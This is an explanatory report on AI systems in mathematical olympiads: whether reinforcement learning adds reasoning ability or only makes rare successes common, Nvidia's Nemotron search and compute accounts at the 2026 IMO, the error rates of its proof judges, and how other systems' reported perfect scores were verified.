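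A model can also miss errors in its own work. Of the three models that Pandit and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. GPT-5 also caught fewer errors in Gemini's solutions than in any other model's, so part of the reason may be that Gemini's errors are hard for any model to detect.

A learned verifier is good enough for an olympiad, where it helps find many correct proofs and human graders catch the wrong ones it accepts. It can't yet replace Lean where nobody will check the result. It also doesn't clearly use less compute. *Pessimistic Verification* cites a Lean-based system that needs hundreds of model calls for an average Putnam problem, while DeepSeek's full search makes more than 4,000 before its first revision. The clear advantage of a learned verifier is that nobody has to translate the problem into Lean, a step that may have limited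 AlphaProof in combinatorics.

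## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes rare ones common

AlphaProof and DeepSeekMath-V2 both learned from their own successful attempts. Reinforcement learning (RL) can reward only attempts that the model has managed to write, so it might only make rare successes common. In that case, the ability would come from the base model, and RL would train the model to produce in one attempt what the base model could find by choosing the best of many. But if RL adds abilities that the base model lacked, an olympiad medal is little evidence of what prediction alone can achieve.

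The usual test gives the base model and the trained model the same large number of attempts at each problem. If the base model eventually solves every problem the trained model solves, reinforcement learning probably didn't add the ability to solve those problems.

### Pass@k and crossing curves

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the standard way to estimate pass@k. The tester draws n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimate is

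pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose one of 200 attempts is correct. Half of all groups of 100 include it, so the estimate of pass@100 is 50 percent. Putting the observed success rate of 0.5 percent into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give only 39 percent, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

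Pass@k measures the score a model can reach if a perfect selector chooses among its k attempts, which may be higher than its score in practice. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one code-writing model solved 37.7 percent of programming problems in a single attempt. Using unit tests to pick the best of 100 attempts raised the score to 77.5 percent, while picking the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability raised it only to 44.5 percent.

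RL can improve a model's results when it gets one attempt per problem, often by a lot, but worsen them when it gets many. Suppose a base model can solve 90 percent of problems, each with a 1 percent chance per attempt, and after RL it can solve only 60 percent, each with an 80 percent chance per attempt.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 48% |
| 16 | 13% | 60% |
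| 64 | 43% | 60% |
| 110 | 60% | 60% |
| 256 | 83% | 60% |

On the problems that both models can solve, the base model would need about 160 attempts and a perfect selector to match one attempt by the trained model. The trained model needs no selector, which is a large practical advantage even if RL has taught it no new mathematics.

A lower curve at large k doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three problems. In one set of attempts, the chances of solving the three problems on each try are 0.1, 70 and 90 percent. In another, they are 5, 10 and 25 percent. The second set is ahead by the twentieth attempt. The first could still solve all three problems, but it would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of solving the hardest.

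### Base models that catch up

The best-known comparison is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025). It tested open base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, alongside versions that other teams had trained with RL. The models had up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six sets of mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to the 2024 AIME.

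The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the AIME, a smaller base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern.

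Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The single-attempt score nearly tripled, while the score at 256 attempts fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. But the loss depended on the algorithm and the test. Three of six RL algorithms slightly beat the base model on the same 821 problems at 256 attempts, and all six beat it on the easier MATH500. Yue and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that base models "consistently" win when given many attempts. Their data do show that RL greatly raised the single-attempt score but barely raised the score at 256 attempts.

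They go further and argue that the trained models' lines of reasoning already exist in the base models. Their evidence is that a base model assigns high probability to its trained version's solutions, but they checked only two problems.

By contrast, training a base model on solutions written by a stronger model clearly raised its score at every number of attempts. These small models could evidently learn to solve more problems, but they didn't learn to do so from their own attempts.

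The training method helps explain why. Most of these models used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a 1 percent success rate, this happens about 92 percent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) both identify this as an obstacle to learning hard problems.

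### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In these tests, an attempt counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. A model that guesses widely therefore has an advantage when each model gets many attempts.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME, they found at least one sound solution by the base model for five of six problems, and one by the trained model for four of six.

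But one of the two base-model solutions printed as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so their difference is right and leads to the correct answer, 73. The method is sound, but the model may have reached the answer by luck or memorized it from its training data.

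*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. It compares the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained with an openly published RL recipe. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each attempt's reasoning several times.

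When only the answers were graded, the base model again caught up with the trained model. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

The judge is a small model, and small models often miss errors in proofs. But missed errors would probably help the base model more, because more of its right answers come from flawed reasoning, so they are unlikely to explain the trained model's lead. However, the judge might also have marked untidy but correct reasoning as wrong.

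Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct answers makes correct reasoning more common, as long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. The proof only covers problems on which some attempts already succeed and others fail, so it explains how RL can amplify good reasoning but not how RL could produce reasoning the model never had. A base model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3 percent, which RL could then have amplified.

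### Proofs that Lean checks

Lean checks every step of a proof, so a model can't get credit for a lucky answer. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an open model that writes Lean proofs, on about 9,600 theorems, then tested it on 200 others. The model had already learned from formal proofs before this training, so it wasn't strictly a base model.

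RL helped a lot with up to 16 attempts per theorem. Beyond that the benefit shrank, and with hundreds of attempts the starting model proved more theorems than the trained one. Guessing therefore can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' result.

He and colleagues traced the problem to which proofs the training reinforced. When several attempts at a theorem were correct, GRPO tended to reinforce the proofs the model was already most likely to write. It almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs, which matter most when a model gets many attempts.

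They therefore cut the reward by up to a quarter for correct proofs that the model was already likely to produce, and trained on each batch twice. In a larger run with these changes, the model proved 88.8 percent of the test theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1 percent for the starting model. At least some of the narrowing therefore came from a flaw in the algorithm that small changes could fix.

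DeepSeek's own RL-trained version of the model also beat the starting model at 128 attempts, scoring 87.5 percent, so RL evidently doesn't always reduce the number of theorems a model can prove. But these results don't show that RL can find proofs that no amount of sampling would find, because He and colleagues deliberately trained on theorems that earlier systems had proved.

### Longer training and harder tasks

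ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, is the best-known argument that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had trained on too narrow a range of problems and stopped too early for real exploration. The team found new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also acknowledged some loss when models were given many attempts. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, which outperformed its starting model even at 1,024 attempts and kept its lead on recent programming problems.

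A later test of released models gives less support to ProRL's claim. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 RL-trained models, including ProRL v2, with the models they started from. Each model made eight attempts per problem, with a limit on the length of each. Yang divided the change in the single-attempt score into three parts:

- Finishing is the gain from answering before the limit.
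- Reliability is the gain from being right more often among finished attempts.
- Reach is the gain from solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the same count in reverse.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5 percent of these apparent gains held up. On physics, ProRL v2's gain at its own training limit came entirely from finishing more problems, although reliability also improved somewhat on the problems that both models finished.

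Few of the gains counted as new abilities, which is striking because eight attempts is a very lenient threshold. But Yang's starting models had already learned from stronger models to reason at length, so RL may have more to add to a true base model.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It applied RL directly to checkpoints from pretraining and found gains at both 1 and 32 attempts. But 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the model learned anything new. In the example with crossing curves, the trained model is far ahead at 32 attempts even though it can solve fewer problems.

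*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In controlled experiments, RL increased the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts only when pretraining had included little of the task and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already solve reliably. Yue and colleagues mostly used standard mathematics and coding tests, which pretraining covers well. The studies that report large gains often use artificial tasks that a base model has rarely seen.

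The clearest gains come from tasks on which the starting model never succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* is a useful example.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it had failed in every sampled attempt. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, as the GRPO formula predicts. Training therefore began by rewarding the share of unit tests that a program passed. Complete solutions remained below 1 percent, but this was enough to switch to the all-or-nothing reward. After about 450 more steps with little visible progress, the success rate climbed sharply, and pass@k eventually rose by nearly 100 percentage points.

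This is strong evidence that RL can take a model from no observed successes to near-certain success. The training needed partial credit to get started, though, and partial credit is easier to give for a program with many unit tests than for an olympiad proof.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave the model teacher-written solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve in 256 attempts, then continued with RL. This raised the average score at 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The gain can't be due to RL alone, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model hadn't found.

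The difference between adding an ability and making a rare one common may also be less sharp than it sounds. In the earlier example of a four-step proof, a model with a 5 percent chance of getting each step right would almost certainly fail in all 1,024 attempts. If RL on easier problems raises that chance to 80 percent, the model completes the proof 41 percent of the time. RL has only made familiar steps more common, but the model can now write a proof that no practical test of the base model would have found.

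Something like this may have happened with AlphaProof, whose earlier versions couldn't match the final one even with vastly more search. It trained on about 80 million statements, while most of these academic experiments used a few thousand problems. Results from small models and short training runs may therefore understate RL's effect on the olympiad systems.

### Testing prediction alone

The most direct test of whether a model can exceed the people who wrote its training data would use no RL. Researchers would take a base model trained before an olympiad, sample thousands of proofs of the new problems, and have experts or Lean check them. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

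Wen and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME are the nearest substitute, because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The base model often reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and it remained behind the model trained with reinforcement learning even after 1,024 attempts. But the AIME is much easier than the IMO and doesn't ask for proofs, and Huang and Yang found that some of the 2025 problems weren't new.

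A newer base model may not be a clean test of learning from human text either. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) counted how often models write "wait", a word that reasoning models commonly use before rechecking a step. A Qwen2.5 base model never used the word in the test. RL raised its MATH-500 score from 10.8 to 91.4 percent, but the trained model wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. The base score was low partly because of the prompt format. The Olmo 3 base model already used the word often, and RL more than doubled its frequency.

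RL apparently amplified this habit but rarely created it. A base model that already has the habit may have learned it from text written by other reasoning models, which were trained with RL. In that case, the base model's success on an olympiad problem would not show what a model can learn from human writing alone.

The base models behind Google's and OpenAI's gold medals are not public, so outsiders can't run the comparison on them. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* finds that checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally have higher pass@k afterwards. If this holds for much larger models, pretraining contributed substantially to the medals, even if the base models would almost never have written a complete proof without RL.

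## Nemotron at the 2026 olympiad, with its compute accounts

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have not said how much computation their 2025 gold medals took. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, published detailed accounts of the computation behind its 2026 entry, which scored 30 of 42 points, one more than gold required. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores that year, according to HotNews.ro, but Nvidia's accounts make it possible to trace where most of its 30 points came from.

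Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe the system and report that official IMO graders marked all six proofs. Nvidia also released the trained models, the training data, the code and the submitted proofs. But few outsiders will be able to rerun the system, which needs 1.5 terabytes of graphics memory according to 郑 (2026) in *英伟达开源 IMO 金牌配方*, a critical article in the Chinese technology press.

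### The search procedure

Nvidia's system uses three checkpoints of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model with 550 billion parameters. The first is the public release. Nvidia made the other two from it, one by fine-tuning on worked examples and the other by further RL. All three write proofs in ordinary English, without Lean, software tools or internet access.

The procedure adapts DeepSeekMath-V2's full search:

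1. Each checkpoint writes 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, which gives 384 attempts per problem. The prompts suggest different strategies. One asks for a chain of small lemmas, for example, and another tells the model to hunt for counterexamples to its own argument.
2. The fine-tuned and RL checkpoints judge every proof eight times each, without a reference solution. Each judgment is 0, 0.5 or 1, on the same scale that DeepSeek's verifier uses. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are 1.
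3. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked ones and attaches up to eight critiques to each. The three checkpoints each write four revisions of every selected proof, or up to 192 in total. The revisions go through the same judging and join the pool. The search can last eight rounds, counting the first.
4. A checkpoint stops writing once one of its proofs has passed, while the others finish the round. This leaves up to three finalists. All three checkpoints mark each finalist 16 times on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submits the one with the highest average of its 48 marks. If nothing has passed, it submits the highest-ranked proof in the pool.

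A search that ran for all eight rounds would produce about 1,700 proofs and 27,600 judgments. DeepSeekMath-V2's full search could produce almost five times as many proofs, and it checks each one 64 times instead of 16.

### Tokens and GPU-hours for each problem

Moshkov and colleagues count the computation used for writing, revising and judging proofs. For each problem, they report how much had been used when the submitted proof was ready and when work stopped.

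| Problem | Points | Round of submitted proof | Tokens to proof | Tokens in all | GPU-hours to proof | GPU-hours in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 million | 218 million | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 318 million | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 641 million | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 million | 231 million | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 million | 253 million | 77 | 534 |
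| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 650 million | 613 | 1,246 |
| Total | 30 | | 707 million | 2.31 billion | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The totals are much higher than the compute used for the submitted proofs because the system finishes any round it has started and, on Problems 3 and 6, kept searching until the session ended. The four complete proofs were ready within 76 minutes and the other two within 100, so the last three hours of each session added nothing to the score.

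Problem 2 took Nemotron about 41 times as many tokens as Problem 1. British students also found it much harder. The British Mathematical Olympiad's results show that all six British contestants solved Problems 1 and 4 and lost only one mark between them on Problem 5, but only two solved Problem 2. The four problems that Nemotron solved were therefore in much the same order of difficulty for the system as for this small group of students. That was not true of AlphaProof, which needed days even for a very easy problem. Nemotron's marks also resemble those of one of Britain's two gold medallists, who scored 7, 7, 0, 7, 7 and 1.

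The four complete proofs were worth 28 points, which would have earned silver. The single points for the failed proofs of Problems 3 and 6 raised the score to gold. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 missed gold with the same 28 points, partly because AlphaProof couldn't earn partial credit.

The whole run used as much computation as about 530 of Nvidia's GB200 chips running throughout both sessions, which would have cost about $24,000 at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports a far cheaper result from a test of several models on the same problems. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, organised its own grading, so this is weak evidence. But if a DeepSeek model can reach gold for anything like 12 cents, most of the cost of Nvidia's run was due to the limits of its model rather than the difficulty of the problems.

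The accounts do not give a single-attempt success rate for any of the six problems. The rate for Problem 1 was probably fairly high. An attempt at one of Nvidia's development problems averaged about 230,000 tokens, so the 5.57 million tokens used on Problem 1 would cover only about 24 attempts of that length, even if none went to judging. For Problem 2, none of the 384 first-round proofs passed, and the submitted proof was a revision.

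The accounts also leave out training. Moshkov and colleagues used 512 GPUs for the fine-tuning and 1,088 for the RL, but do not say for how long. Before the contest, they also chose the fine-tuned checkpoint from several by its results on 133 proof problems.

### More attempts or different attempts

Nvidia tested the design on 30 other problems. Twenty came from a set of 200 new ones that the company wrote with the olympiad coach Titu Andreescu, and ten came from recent contests. In an early run, the public version had failed on ten of the 30. A jury of three models from other companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) marked each proof from 0 to 7, and the lowest mark counted. If the marks differed by more than two points, the jurors read each other's assessments and marked again. The maximum total score was 210.

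One experiment looked only at the first round, before any revision, and used eight judgments by the RL checkpoint to accept and rank proofs.

| Attempts per problem | Tokens for writing | Problems with an accepted proof | Score of top-ranked proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL 128 | 0.76 billion | 13 | 135 |
| RL 256 | 1.59 billion | 14 | 139 |
| Fine-tuned 128 | 1.60 billion | 11 | 127 |
| RL 128, public 128 | 1.06 billion | 13 | 140 |
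| RL 128, fine-tuned 64 | 1.55 billion | 15 | 159 |
| RL 128, fine-tuned 128 | 2.36 billion | 18 | 159 |

Doubling the RL checkpoint's attempts raised the score by 4 points, while using about the same number of tokens on 64 attempts by the fine-tuned checkpoint raised it by 24. The 20-point difference is equivalent to about three problems out of 30, so another run could easily give a different figure.

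The overlap between the two checkpoints is better evidence. With 128 attempts each, they produced accepted proofs for 18 problems in total. Both solved six of these, the RL checkpoint alone solved seven, and the fine-tuned checkpoint alone solved five. In another 128 attempts, the RL checkpoint solved just one of those five.

The formula for pass@k predicts this if the two checkpoints have very different chances of solving the same problem. Suppose the RL checkpoint solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the fine-tuned one solves it 5 percent of the time. Going from 128 to 256 attempts raises the RL checkpoint's chance of at least one success from 1.3 to 2.5 percent. Adding 64 attempts by the fine-tuned checkpoint raises the combined chance to about 96 percent.

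郑 writes that RL added no mathematical knowledge to Nemotron and only changed how often it uses what it already knew. The training method is consistent with this. Nvidia ran RL on 9,597 problems that the public version had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, so the model never practised on one it had failed every time. But in 128 attempts, the public version solved no problem that the RL checkpoint hadn't also solved. In the earlier academic experiments, the model before RL often solved extra problems when it had many attempts. Nemotron's test may have been too small to show this, and the public version had already gone through RL.

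### What revision added

The full system's score on accepted proofs rose from 91 after the first round to 160 after the second and 167 after the third, where it stayed. The number of problems with an accepted proof rose from 13 to 24 over those three rounds and later reached 25. The best single checkpoint, the RL checkpoint, rose from 47 to 152 over eight rounds, though with a third as many first-round attempts.

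Revision improved the mathematics by less than the rise from 91 to 167. A proof counts towards this score only if all 16 judgments are favourable, and the judges reject most correct proofs. When the jury marked the top-ranked proof for every problem, accepted or not, the total was 158 after the first round and 188 after all eight. The rules for picking the top proofs differed slightly between the two totals, but revision seems to have added about 30 points of real mathematics. Much of the rest of the rise probably came from rewording and repairing proofs that were already right or nearly right.

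Other experiments with the public version suggest that revision plays a large role. Of 51 problems on which no first-round proof had passed, revision had led to accepted proofs for 44 by the ninth round. More elaborate methods did no better. Sharing lessons between different proofs of the same problem led to accepted proofs for 42, and combining four different proofs into one solved as many problems as revising them one at a time.

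Moshkov and colleagues also tested whether they could save computation by judging each first-round proof only three times and revising just the best 32. They took the problems that the normal system had solved by revision and traced each accepted proof back to the first-round proof it came from. For 44 percent of these problems, the shortcut would have discarded that first-round proof. Human experts marked the 14 final proofs that the shortcut would have lost and found 13 fully correct. The other was for a problem whose statement lacked some assumptions.

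A first draft with a broken step is useless in best-of-n sampling, but it can be worth keeping if the system revises its drafts. Such a system needs a judge that can identify which broken drafts are close to working.

### How often the judges were wrong

Moshkov and colleagues collected 300 proofs from the 30 development problems to measure the judges' errors. The jury gave full marks to about 123 of them, which count as correct here. The last column in the table below follows from the two error rates.

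| Judges | Favourable judgments needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 63% |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 83% |
| RL and fine-tuned (used at the IMO) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 92% |
| RL and fine-tuned | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 63% |
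| RL and fine-tuned | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 65% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% | 91% |

The test rejects four fifths of the correct proofs, but rejecting a correct proof does much less harm than accepting a wrong one. A correct proof that fails the test stays near the top of the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it at the end. A wrong proof that passes stops its checkpoint from writing more proofs, and the whole search ends with that round.

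Allowing two unfavourable judgments out of 16 would have let in one more wrong proof for roughly every correct one it rescued.

The checkpoints' errors differ a good deal. The fine-tuned checkpoint passed eight wrong proofs when judging alone, and the RL checkpoint caught six of them. 郑 is therefore only partly right that extra votes add little because all three checkpoints come from the same base model and share its blind spots. The other two proofs got past every judge. One had lost a single mark for a small logical error. The other deserved zero because it relied on an invalid claim that the columns of an arrangement could swap places, and a counterexample refutes its answer. Each of the three checkpoints gave this proof full marks all eight times, so no rule for counting those 24 votes could have rejected it without also rejecting good proofs with the same unanimous support.

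For that proof, another hundred votes from the same models would probably have made no difference. 郑 suggests using judges with different base models, programs that search for counterexamples, or a proof assistant for suitable parts of the proof. Any of these could have caught the error because they don't depend on how Nemotron evaluates proofs.

Moshkov and colleagues measured the 1.1 percent false-accept rate on a sample they had deliberately filled with difficult, high-scoring proofs. If that rate applied to every proof in the search, about four of 384 wrong proofs would pass. At the olympiad, no proof of Problem 3 or 6 passed in at least 384 attempts each, so ordinary wrong proofs are evidently easier to reject. The measured rate is still a reason for caution about long searches, because revision steadily turns crude errors into subtle ones.

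### The scores for Problems 3 and 6

At the end of the contest, the system estimated its own score at about 32 points. The jury of outside models later marked the proofs and reached about the same total. The four complete proofs account for 28 points, so both estimates implied about four points combined for the proofs of Problems 3 and 6, while the official graders gave them two.

Two points on two proofs is not much evidence for what Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot, especially since the search judges score only 0, 0.5 or 1 and do not follow the olympiad's marking scheme. The judges never accepted either proof, so the search continued. Their mistake was to overrate incomplete work, and earlier tests had already found models poor at awarding partial credit.

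The same mistake may have inflated the development results. Of the full system's 188 points, 21 came from five problems on which no proof had passed, an average of 4.2 out of 7 per problem. At the olympiad, human graders gave one point each to the two proofs submitted for such problems.

Problem 6, as stated in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026), concerns a sequence of whole numbers greater than 1. Each term after the first is the smallest number that is larger than the previous term and shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Starting from 15, the sequence goes 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, and then repeats these eight numbers with 30 added (45, 48, 50 and so on). The task is to prove that the sequence repeats in this way whatever its first term.

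Nvidia let the search continue after the contest. In the eighth round, after almost eight and a half hours, it found a better proof of Problem 6. Human mathematicians without the official marking scheme gave this proof 4 out of 7, which would have raised the total to 33. The extra time used another 610 million tokens and 890 GPU-hours, but did not improve the solution to Problem 3. The judges ranked the new proof of Problem 6 above the one the system had submitted, but refused to accept it. They were right to refuse, because a proof worth four points is incomplete, though 郑 treats the refusal as a sign that they were too strict.

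Without a sound judge such as Lean, a longer search has more chances to accept a wrong proof, as in Huang and Yang's pipeline. The judge must therefore become stricter as the search grows, and Nvidia could make its judge stricter only by also rejecting most of the correct proofs.

Nemotron's programming result is a useful comparison because programs can be tested easily by running them. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a version of the same 550-billion-parameter model that entered the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. Different training and a different contest could explain part of the contrast with the 30 out of 42 in mathematics. The abstract also reports that, for a smaller model on the 2025 problems, training raised the score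 from 130 to 291, and a loop of testing and revising raised it to 468. Moshkov and colleagues don't separate the effects of training and search on the olympiad problems for the mathematics system.

### Proofs written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The fine-tuned checkpoint learned from proofs written by a model, not by people, which raises an awkward question about the author ceiling. Nvidia started with 15,879 hard problems from Art of Problem Solving. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote several proofs of each, using up to 400,000 tokens per attempt. If none seemed fully correct, it revised its work up to three times in response to criticism.

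The final training set has 414,890 examples, of which about 59,000 are proofs and 68,000 are revisions. The other 70 percent are judgments of proofs, or judgments of those judgments, which may be why this checkpoint became the strictest judge of the three. The filters Moshkov and colleagues list remove truncated or badly formatted proofs, but not incorrect ones. Nemotron therefore learned from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures as well as its successes, whereas AlphaProof's RL training used only proofs that Lean had confirmed.

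DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also learned its mathematics from more than human writing. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields, using fine-tuning and then RL. It then merged them into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes text and is trained to bring its predictions closer to the experts'.

People still wrote the problems and much of the text behind both companies' base models. But between that text and Nemotron's proofs, DeepSeek's model went through at least one round of RL in which it learned from its own successful attempts. "Human-written training data" is therefore a misleading description of what the fine-tuned checkpoint imitated, although the process did begin with such data.

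This matters for the author ceiling because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is now one of the authors. If it can prove things the human authors could not, Nemotron could surpass those people just by imitating it well, even if imitation never takes a model past its source. The fine-tuning would then have passed on an ability that came from RL. Moshkov and colleagues do not report DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results on the same 30 problems, so it is unclear whether Nemotron has caught up with the model that wrote its proofs.

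## Perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad

Nemotron's 30 points were enough for gold at the 2026 olympiad, but several other AI systems reportedly scored the maximum of 42. Some of these scores are stronger evidence than others, depending on who marked the proofs and how many attempts each system could choose from.

| System | Score | Who marked the proofs | Attempts behind each marked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
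| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers, according to press reports | Not disclosed |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Human experts and a panel of three models | One, fixed in advance |
| Four models tested by the investor Deedy Das | 42 each | AI agents | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by Cline | 42 | Two models, with a third to settle disagreements | Best of several |

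### Huawei and Xiaohongshu

The first two perfect scores came from Huawei and from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company also known as RedNote. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the organisers then graded its model's proofs.

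Official grading would make Celia's and dots-note-3.0's perfect scores the most authoritative, but the evidence that they were officially graded comes from the companies. The Straits Times quotes no organiser, whereas in 2025 the IMO's president publicly confirmed Google's result. The claim is still plausible, because Moshkov and colleagues report that official graders also marked Nemotron's proofs. The evidence is a little weaker for Celia than for dots-note-3.0. Jurnalul (2026), a Romanian newspaper, reports that the organisers marked both, but the Huawei statement quoted in The Straits Times describes Celia's abilities without mentioning official grading.

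Neither result shows how well a model performs in a single attempt. Xiaohongshu said the rules barred people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among several solutions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). Such a rule still allows a program to choose among solutions, as Nvidia's program did. The newspaper adds that neither company has published enough detail to compare model size, computation or number of attempts.

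*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of three models in its family and that Xiaohongshu plans to release it openly. Anyone with the weights could then measure how often the model succeeds in a single attempt, although by then a test would need new problems.

### Claude Opus 5 and the first proof in the packet

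Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 5 in a way that separates the results of single attempts from the results of selecting among attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published eight days after the exam, describes the procedure. Anthropic instructed the model to write a rigorous, self-contained proof for each problem and gave it no tools and no outside program to manage its work. Each attempt could use up to 256,000 tokens, or roughly 190,000 words.

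Opus 5 made four independent attempts at each problem, for 24 proofs in total. Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview) judged every proof against a marking scheme. Another model had written the scheme, and Anthropic had checked it against published solutions. A proof counted as correct only if all three judges agreed, and all 24 passed. Human experts then marked the first proof in each problem's packet and gave each one 7 out of 7.

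Anthropic had specified in advance which of the four proofs the experts would mark. If it had picked the most convincing one instead, the marks would have measured the model and the selector together. Suppose a model writes a correct proof 60 percent of the time on every problem. With four attempts at each problem and a perfect selector, it would get a perfect score 86 percent of the time. With one attempt fixed in advance, it would do so only 5 percent of the time, however many other attempts it made.

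The six marks from human experts are good evidence of a high pass@1, though by themselves they are compatible with an average success rate not far above 60 percent. The full set of 24 gives a tighter estimate, because a model with an average rate of 88 percent would get all 24 right at most 5 percent of the time. But this estimate depends on the panel, and two of its three judges are also Claude models. Success rates on individual problems are less certain. A model that solves the hardest problem half the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of solving it four times in a row.

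As an exception to the procedure, Anthropic replaced any attempt that reached the token limit with a new one at a lower effort setting, which happened for one of the 24 solutions. The replacement did not depend on the quality of the proof, so it is a much milder form of selection than best-of-four. But a student who runs out of time does not get another attempt. Under that rule, the model would have had at most 23 successes in 24 attempts. Anthropic does not say whether the replacement was one of the six proofs that the experts marked. If it was, the model's score without it could have been as low as 35.

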